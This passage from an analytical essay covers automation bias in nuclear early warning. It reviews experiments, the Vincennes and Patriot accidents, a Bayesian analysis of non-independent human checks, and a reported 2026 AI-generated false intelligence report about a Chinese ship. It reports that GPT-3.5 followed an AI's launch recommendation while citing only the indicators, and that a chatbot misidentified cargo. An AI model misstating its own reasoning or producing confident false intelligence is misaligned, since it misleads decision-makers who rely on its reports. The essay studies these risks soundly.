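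Having three analysts use one model also removes one of the clues that helped officers in June 1980, who grew suspicious because the command posts' screens disagreed. The analysts' assessments would be consistent, much as the test data was in 1979, when officers recognised the alarm as false only because some people could check the sensors directly.

During the American war with Iran, the American military was preparing to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to a CNN report of September 2026 that Keating describes. That belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. It isn't public how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer,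 told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

The imaginary president could recover some independence by asking the analysts what each of them had looked at besides the model. If one analyst had examined the radar returns separately and still agreed, the agreement would be real evidence. If none had, the president would at least know that the three briefings added little to the model's output, and could ask someone to check the sensor data while there was still time.

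## How readily people follow or reject a machine's advice

Whether a president or an officer would check the evidence behind a machine's conclusion depends partly on habits that psychologists can measure. One such habit is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake, errors of commission and errors of omission (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt, as when a warning officer reports an attack because software mistook sunlight for missiles. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, as when an officer misses a real launch that the software filtered off the screen.

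Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's output when following it would have been better. Someone who avoids one of these faults doesn't necessarily have the other, and the same crew can show both on different days. Agreeing with a machine isn't in itself evidence of bias, because the machine may be right.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring in airliner cockpits. In simulated flights, volunteers with a usually reliable computer aid missed events that it failed to announce, although people without the aid noticed most of them on the same gauges. Volunteers also followed wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted. Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,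 2026) cites a later review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The term "algorithm aversion" dates from 2015, when researchers found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it forecast better than they did.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Most of the early research concerned pilots or small groups of Americans, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. (Lauren Kahn is an author of all three works named so far.) Participants had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They learned which features of the wings and tail to look for, and practised on five aircraft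 with feedback and no time limit. Then they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to an AI or a human analyst, and described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In reality, the researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

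People with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. In their statistical model, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, novices distrust AI, people with some exposure know what it can do but not how it fails, and experts know both.

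The curve is plausible but fairly shallow, and there is little data at its upper end, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The peak was close to the average score, so "a little knowledge" describes a typical adult. The percentages also include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a wrong answer, rather than abandoning a right one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

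Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who identified none correctly. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The advice in this experiment was worthless, since it was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers. Participants could not have known this because they got no feedback after the practice rounds.

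When the researchers described the adviser as well tested, participants followed the human analyst more often than the AI, but they followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing.

### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

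| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Rate of following wrong advice in the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, gives roughly double the rates because it uses only trials in which the AI was wrong. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in half of these trials, the cadets made 20 errors in 258 trials, or 7.8%, and the public made 143 in 796, or 18%. These are close to the regression's figures, which are the better measure of how often wrong advice misleads people. Even the regression's figures probably understate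 how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, since some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI gave it.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less trustworthy. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that the cadets turned down good advice almost nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, because they got 77% of the practice aircraft right and must often have agreed with the AI from the start. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, even if that answer already matched the AI's. The totals therefore don't establish Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and the true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower than 44%.

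The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Cadets receive some training in AI, but they were also admitted to a selective academy and were much better at the task. The public's average practice score was 52%. The regression adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, and neither predicted who would make errors. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public took theirs in 2022, before chatbots were widely used.

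The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young people in the public sample hardly responded to the description of testing. The cadets' response is encouraging about their judgement, because evidence of testing ought to affect trust, though they had only the researchers' word that the adviser had been tested.

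The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the researchers could not see whether people became less watchful while waiting for a prompt.

### A simulated crisis with North Korea

In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao tested automation bias in a situation much closer to Petrov's. The 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, such as an abrupt near-silence in communications. Participants had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first.

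One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also read risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated the assessments. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One of the groups with AI saw assessments that roughly matched the outcome all four times, while the other saw one unreasonably high estimate in a low-risk crisis.

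In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Of the people who had seen only accurate assessments from the AI, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail.

These percentages are consistent with launches by 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 people. Tao found the difference statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 48% for people with the reliable AI and 3% to 23% for people without AI.

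The AI's assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it gave them no new facts. They might reasonably have thought the AI was better at interpreting the indicators, but its four successes were weak evidence of that, since random guessing would get four yes-or-no calls right one time in sixteen. The AI's estimate of 67% also mattered because, across the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61%. Anyone who simply adopted the AI's estimate would have been above that threshold.

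The experiment's most important limit is that no group received the same bad advice from a human. Tao acknowledges that a credible human assessment might have swayed people just as much, so the effect may not be specific to automation. This is a serious possibility, because participants in the aircraft studies followed human analysts about as readily as AI. If people defer to any confident adviser with a good record, putting a human analyst between the software and the president won't solve the problem unless the analyst has checked the evidence.

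The result also calls for caution because about 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, nothing real was at stake, and there was only one test crisis. Tao thinks participants who saw the AI fail went back to relying on their own reasoning, which would support using simulated failures in training. But they may have just stopped listening to the AI, as people did in the early experiments on algorithm aversion. To tell the difference, Tao would have needed another test crisis in which the AI correctly warned of a danger that was easy to miss.

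Tao also ran the crises on two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. After four accurate AI assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its stated justification was that the indicators were high-risk, with no mention of the AI's advice. Both models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but they are a reason to test whether a second AI that reads the first one's output would catch its mistakes.

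### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Writers on automation often cite two American military accidents as examples of opposite errors. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised combat system that tracks aircraft and can guide missiles towards them. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output, which would make the disaster a clear case of algorithm aversion. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give a similar account.

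The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), doesn't support this account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of its findings that Aegis had collected accurate data but "was never advertised as being capable of identifying" an aircraft's type. The crew had no identification from Aegis to reject, but they misreported or ignored accurate measurements, including altitude readings that showed the airliner climbing.

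The mistake began when an operator picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airport that the airliner had just left. Once the crew believed they were tracking an F-14, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than a minute to decide.

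That officer relied too much on a colleague, not on a machine. The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that the report settled the captain's decision by itself, while General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more of the blame on the software's design. Aegis had no indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer at the contractor had argued fiercely for one. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. By one reconstruction, Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft coming in to land. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead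 of the airliner. If so, some of the crew trusted the computer too much.

Automation bias explains the Patriot accidents better, though only in part. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, and both crew members died. The software had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Less than two weeks later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts these as two of 11 engagements. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, including one in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

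Hawley, an Army psychologist with decades of Patriot experience, led the Army's later study of how Patriot crews worked. He writes that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, which was to trust the system without question. Their training consisted largely of rote drills. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the incidents the system was in a mode that required human approval, and a person approved the attack on a misidentified aircraft. The Tornado shootdown fits that description and is a clear error of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice.

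The F/A-18 was lost through a different kind of failure. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer had either forgotten or never known. The order therefore let the system fire at once, without anyone knowingly approving the shot. The interceptor found no missile where the track had been and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

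Patriot crews also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that heard only that the software classified 99.99% of aircraft correctly would have trusted those warnings far too much. Nuclear attacks are much rarer than missile attacks in a war, so an even larger share of warnings from an equally accurate nuclear warning system would be false.

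The Army and the Navy used fairly similar technology on opposite principles. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several sailors identify each radar track and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail. Crews in both services unintentionally killed people. The Vincennes crew needed a clear display and someone to look at it, and the Patriot crews needed a way to find out whether a track was false. Telling the crews to trust their systems more or less would not have fixed either problem.

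### What carries over to warning crews and heads of state

None of the three experiments tested serving warning officers or political leaders, so applying a figure such as 31% or 8% to them would be a mistake. There are good reasons to expect either more or less bias in a real crisis.

Stress, workload and complexity are the main reasons to expect warning crews to rely on a machine's advice more than Tao's participants did. Those participants had 25 indicators in plain language, whereas a real system might combine thousands, too many for anyone to review in time. A crew might also have worked with the system for years without seeing it make a serious mistake. An Army general told Hawley's laboratory that a Patriot crew's work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert under those conditions.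 He adds that the Army moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

However, people who are good at a task rely less on advice, and warning crews know their sensors far better than the public knows aircraft. The officers who dealt with NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 checked the computer's output against the sensors. By the Space Force's count, crews today see far more false tracks than real events, and in that respect they resemble the participants who had watched Tao's AI fail. Software that removes most of the false tracks would also remove much of this daily evidence that the machine can be wrong.

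A head of state has less protection of this kind. Most presidents and prime ministers can't interpret radar data, so they resemble the participants who did badly during practice and switched most often. Unless they have taken an unusual interest in AI, they probably know about as much about it as an average adult, and Horowitz and Kahn found the most switching at that level of knowledge. Leaders would have minutes to decide, and few are likely to have rehearsed the decision often.

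Leaders have strong reasons to hesitate before following a machine's advice. People may put more effort into a decision when the stakes are very high, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Tao cites evidence that senior decision-makers are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. A president might therefore refuse to launch on a machine's recommendation when a survey volunteer would agree. But that reluctance may not extend to steps short of a launch.

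A leader who would never launch nuclear weapons on a machine's advice might well put forces on alert because of it, since an alert can look like a sensible precaution even when the warning is doubtful. Tao points out that the other side could see the alert as an unprovoked threat and respond with its own alert, which would then seem to confirm the machine's warning.

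## How much a second check is worth when it is not independent

Nobody has published a measurement of how often real warning crews defer to a machine. We can still work out how much their deference would reduce the value of a second check, because probability theory gives a rule for how far a second opinion should raise confidence in the first. The result depends heavily on whether the two opinions can be wrong independently.

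### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. According to Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if there isn't)

These figures are illustrative because the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of an attack in any one warning period is 1 in 100,000. The machine detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 period in 10,000. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. Multiplying the initial odds of about 1 to 100,000 by 9,900 gives odds of roughly 0.1 to 1, or a 9% chance of attack after an alarm.

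If ten million periods contain about 100 attacks, a machine that detects 99 of them and raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 periods will produce about 1,000 false alarms. About ten out of eleven of its alarms will therefore be false, because the base rate of attacks (how common they are) is so low.

If an officer then checks each alarm against other evidence and approves 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, the officer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the chance of attack from 9% to about 65%. This officer is much less accurate than the machine but still rejects 950 of the 1,000 false alarms. Multiplying the machine's and officer's ratios is valid only if whatever caused the machine's false alarm does not also make the officer more likely to approve it.

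### What copying costs

Suppose instead that the officer copies the machine in a share *c* of cases and judges independently in the rest. The officer then approves a fraction *c* + 0.05(1 − *c*) of false alarms and *c* + 0.95(1 − *c*) of real alarms. If *c* is 0.8, these fractions are 81% and 99%. The likelihood ratio of the officer's approval falls from 19 to 1.2, and approval raises the chance of attack only from 9% to about 11%.

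| In ten million warning periods | Independent officer | Officer copies 80% of the time | Officer copies 80% of the time, machine's false alarms halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| False alarms approved | 50 | 810 | 405 |
| Real alarms approved, out of 99 | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Chance that an approved alarm is real | 65% | 11% | 20% |

The last column shows how improving the machine could make the arrangement worse. If engineers halve the machine's false alarms and the officer responds by trusting it more, so that *c* rises from 0 to 0.8, the officer would approve about eight times as many false alarms. If a warning period is one day, that means approving one about every 68 years instead of every 550. To keep that number from rising, the engineers would have to cut the machine's false alarms to about a sixteenth of their original rate.

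A much smaller change in the officer's habits would also cancel the benefit of halving the false alarms. An officer who copies the machine in just over one case in twenty approves twice as many false alarms as one who never copies it.

Engineers who assess human error at nuclear power plants use an equation of the same form. Their standard handbook gives weights of 5%, 14% and 50% for low, moderate and high dependence between one operator action and the next. In the example, using these weights for *c* would reduce the 65% to 49%, 34% and 16%. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the weights never had a documented basis, although engineers have used them for more than forty years. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one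 or two cases in which the same person failed two consecutive tasks, so the estimates don't show how often an officer would copy a machine.

At the extreme, where *c* is 1, approval adds nothing. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought the American warning system already left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication ...".

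When an officer who copies the machine most of the time does refuse, the refusal must come from independent judgement, because an officer who is copying never refuses. It therefore lowers the odds of attack by the same factor of 19 as a refusal from an officer who always judges independently, but it happens much less often.

### The case for an officer who usually agrees

The benefit of copying is that the officer approves 99% of real alarms instead of 95%. In ten million periods, this means approving four more real alarms. Even with the better machine, it also means approving about 355 more false alarms, or about 90 for each extra real one. Copying would be worthwhile only if failing to approve a real alarm were at least 90 times as bad as approving a false one.

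Whether a second check that tends to agree with the first is much worse than an independent one depends on what approval leads to. For a junior crew whose approval only starts a conference, a false alarm does little harm and a missed attack may do a lot, so a tendency to agree could be sensible. For the last person before a launch order, a false alarm may do more harm than a missed attack. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, proposed a method for calculating the risks of an accidental strike and of a failure to respond under four policies, ranging from launch after impact to launch on warning.

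### How the assumptions could fail

The chance of attack before any alarm is the least certain number in the example. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy". If the starting chance were 1 in a million, an alarm would raise it to 1%, and an independent officer's approval would then raise it to only 16%.

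In a crisis, the starting chance of attack could be much higher. If it were 1 in 1,000, the machine's alarm alone would raise it to 91%. An independent officer's refusal would still bring that down to 34%, which could well change a president's decision. An officer who copied the machine 80% of the time would catch only a fifth as many false alarms as an independent officer.

Tension is a legitimate reason to raise the starting chance, but it is not the same as detecting a missile. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two sufficed for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of the two, so a false alarm from a single sensor would have been enough to produce such an assessment.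 In the example, moving from peacetime to a crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100, while a second, independent sensor as good as the machine would multiply them by 9,900, so treating the two as equal greatly overstates the evidence that tension provides.

A crisis could also change how the officer judges an alarm. Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet officers could dismiss false alarms because they expected any nuclear war to follow a long period of tension and knew their equipment was unreliable. A long crisis would remove the first reason, and a more reliable machine would remove the second. If both happened, *c* might rise at the same time as the starting chance.

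Separate checks can be wrong together if they share a source of error. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, who thought separate sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing. In January 1978, by Podvig's account, a Soviet radar commander showed a visiting official the warning computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command centre, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The centres had all depended on a single source.

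Two checks can fail together even if neither copies the other and they share no faulty data. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) reviews experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. A second program still helped on average, but less than it would have if the failures had been independent. The usual explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. For example, an unfamiliar rocket on an odd path might confuse both a classifier and an experienced officer.

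Even modest doubt about whether two systems fail independently greatly reduces the reliability an assessor can claim for the pair. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate that an assessor who is only 90% sure that joint failures are no more frequent than independence would imply can safely claim a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000. After 2,000 tests without a joint failure, the assessor can safely claim about one in 48,000.

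The example treats false alarms as accidents, but an adversary trying to provoke or confuse a government could cause errors deliberately. It could jam or deceive the government's sensors during a crisis and target the faults that the machine and the officer share. Blair also reported that NORAD was so worried about sabotage that it treated an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Under that rule, an adversary could have created evidence of an attack by jamming a sensor, without having to imitate a missile.

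### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have estimated how often false alarms might cause a war, and their answers vary enormously depending on what they assume about independence and about leaders. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, uses NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983, which show six threat assessment conferences, all between 1978 and 1980. Marsh treated this as about one false alarm a year, and took that rate as the upper limit on how often a president who relied on one kind of sensor might launch by mistake.

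A president who waited for both satellites and radar would launch by mistake only if two false alarms overlapped for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed for carrying out a launch. With a missile flight of thirty minutes, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms occur independently and at random, that would happen no more than once in 19,467 years on average.

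Nearly all of the difference between one year and 19,467 years comes from assuming independence. If one false alarm in a thousand came from something that caused false readings in both kinds of sensor for long enough, the average wait would fall to about 950 years. The one-year figure is too pessimistic because Marsh's version of launch on warning requires the sensor site to confirm the threat, and in all six cases the site reported that it had detected nothing.

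In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. This estimate is the chance of a dangerous alarm, not the chance that a leader would act on it. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming automatic retaliation if officers took too long to resolve one.

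Barrett and colleagues added estimates of how often crises occur and how leaders might respond. Their median estimate of the chance of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. Barrett and colleagues assume false alarms are independent, arrive at a constant rate and are about as common as they were from 1977 to 1983.

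The range is so wide partly because no leader is known to have launched on a false alarm. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjust for the number of times the event could have happened but didn't. They knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With one such case and no launch, the average estimate of the probability of launch would be one in three. Podvig doubts that even this case counts, because no disinterested source has confirmed that Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active that day, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated it to him the next day.

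In this model, cutting false alarms reduces the risk by a smaller proportion. This results from the method of estimation, so it does not support the worry about complacent officers. Barrett and colleagues use the number of false alarms that officers have already stopped to estimate how often they would pass one to the president, so fewer past alarms leave less evidence that officers stop them. Those officers could compare the sensors themselves, so their record would be a poor guide to a system in which software made the comparison.

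Lundgren (2018) estimates in *What Are the Odds?* that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years was more than 50%, or about 1% a year if the risk was constant. That figure includes wars that grow out of crises and conventional fighting, so it isn't an estimate of the danger from false alarms alone.

### Whether a good enough machine would make the check unnecessary

AI can process far more sensor data than people can, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. If so, a fallible officer could in principle eventually do more harm than good. In the example, if the two kinds of mistake were equally bad, this would happen once the machine's false alarms fell below about one in 1.9 million periods, because the independent officer would then reject more real attacks than false alarms. If a mistaken launch were worse than a delayed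 response, the machine's false alarm rate would have to be even lower.

It is hard to know when a machine has become that good. If 99% of its alarms are to be real, false alarms must be about 100 times rarer than attacks. In the example, that means one false alarm in 10 million periods, a thousandfold improvement. If each period is one day, engineers would need about 82,000 years without a false alarm to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

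Engineers could shorten the wait by running the machine on archived data and simulated faults. But such tests cover only the conditions that someone recorded or thought to simulate, and the alarms of 1979 and 1983 came from conditions that the designers had not foreseen or believed they had excluded. Good test results would also be weak evidence of how the machine would perform against an adversary who had studied how to fool it.

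## How machine outputs shape a decision before it reaches the leader

The worked example concerned an officer who knows that an alarm came from a machine and can decide whether to check it. A president or prime minister may not know that a machine was involved at all. The argument behind this worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders decide on the basis of briefings, because they have neither the time nor the training to read the raw evidence.
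2. Their staffs increasingly use AI to prepare those briefings.
3. Sources and doubts drop out of a report as people shorten it and pass it upwards.
4. A leader can therefore confirm a machine's conclusion without knowing that it came from a machine.

Leaders depend on briefings. In an American warning conference, the president hears an assessment instead of reading sensor data, and in a slower crisis, a leader mostly reads summaries of other summaries.

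There is good evidence that intelligence and planning staffs use AI, but no public evidence that its output has reached a nuclear conference. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA was already using older kinds of AI to translate material and to alert analysts after hours to events they should come in and look at, so software was already affecting what analysts read first. Elbaum and Panter (2025) wrote in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the US government was using large language models (AI systems trained on text, such as ChatGPT) to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, which includes AI decision support at every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

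People left sources and doubts out of reports long before AI. Petrov apparently left his doubts out of his report, and an officer on the Vincennes passed on a colleague's altitude reading without checking it. AI may make the problem worse. A clear, well-organised report used to be at least weak evidence that somebody had spent time on the material, but software can now produce one in seconds, whether or not anyone has read the sources. An analyst who gets a follow-up question may also have no idea how the software reached its conclusion.

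### Selection, summary, confidence and order

The choice of which reports to include in a briefing can mislead a leader even when every report is accurate. Suppose a crisis staff has six independent reports. Three are each four times as likely if an enemy is preparing to attack as if it isn't, and the other three are each four times as likely if it isn't. Together they cancel out, so a leader who put the odds of attack at 1 to 100 before reading all six should keep that estimate. If software ranks the reports by how alarming they are and the briefing has room for only three, the leader sees only the alarming ones. Taken at face value, these multiply the odds by 64 and raise the leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 1% to 39%.

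A leader may be assessing evidence from which a machine ranking has already removed every report that contradicted the rest. A leader who knew about the ranking could ask what it had left out, but a finished briefing doesn't usually list its omissions.

Summaries lose doubts in a similar way. An analyst might think it 80% likely that a ship belongs to a certain company. If it does, it may be 80% likely that the company supplies a weapons programme, and if both are true, 80% likely that the ship's cargo is part of that supply. The whole chain is then only 51% likely. A writer who drops the word "probably" at each step ends up stating flatly that the ship is carrying weapons parts. People often do this, and a language model asked for three crisp sentences may do it too.

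A confidence score can restore some of that doubt, but only if the reader knows how to interpret the score. Nobody can check a warning of nuclear attack against hundreds of past cases, as they could a weather forecaster's 70%, so the figure may come from simulations, from ordinary missile launches or from the wording the language model generated. Once an aide has turned the figure into "high confidence", the leader can't tell where it came from.

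The order of the options matters most when there is little time to discuss them. AI Frontiers' essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. It cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which many of the most dangerous options came up in the first days and the Americans had time to discard them. If software drafts the list of options in a crisis that lasts minutes, leaders may lock in on whatever it puts at the top.

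### The case that leaders will keep judging for themselves

Despite that warning, the essay mainly argues against the fear that AI will start a nuclear war. It says political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives, or blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. They are self-confident and wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone order a launch. Voters would also object, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share control.

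The essay also finds little military demand for AI in nuclear decisions. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance, whereas conventional forces need help finding small, moving targets. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

Most of this could be true without affecting the argument about briefings. A leader can notice that advice conflicts with their own judgement only if they formed that judgement independently of the advice. If an AI summary has already convinced a president that an enemy is fuelling its missiles, a recommendation to raise the alert level will seem like common sense. Distrust of AI doesn't help much either, because a president can apply it only to advice they know came from AI. The essay itself reports that AI-generated images have misled heads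 of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and presumably none of them had decided to defer to a machine.

The lack of military demand is a better objection, because it challenges the premise that AI is entering nuclear staff work at all. But AI could still influence nuclear decisions through conventional intelligence staffs, which do use it. Lin expects nuclear use to grow out of a conventional war, and in such a war leaders would learn about the enemy largely from these staffs. A military requesting software to summarise satellite images would not mention nuclear decisions, even if the summaries could later inform them.

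Leaders have beliefs that don't come from briefings, and these give them some protection against misleading machine outputs. A president convinced that nobody would launch a surprise attack needs a great deal of evidence to think otherwise. The essay is therefore probably right that a leader wouldn't launch nuclear weapons on a machine's recommendation alone. Its argument is much less reassuring about smaller military steps that a leader or commander takes because of a false belief.

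The essay, published in June 2026, said that nobody had linked AI use in that year's war between the United States and Iran to these worries. CNN made that link three months later, in its story about the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded.

### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that the false intelligence about nuclear components on board had circulated across the US military that spring. Other outlets' accounts of the CNN story add detail on how the error arose and outline how officials caught it. All of this reporting relies on four anonymous sources.

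An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst didn't notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

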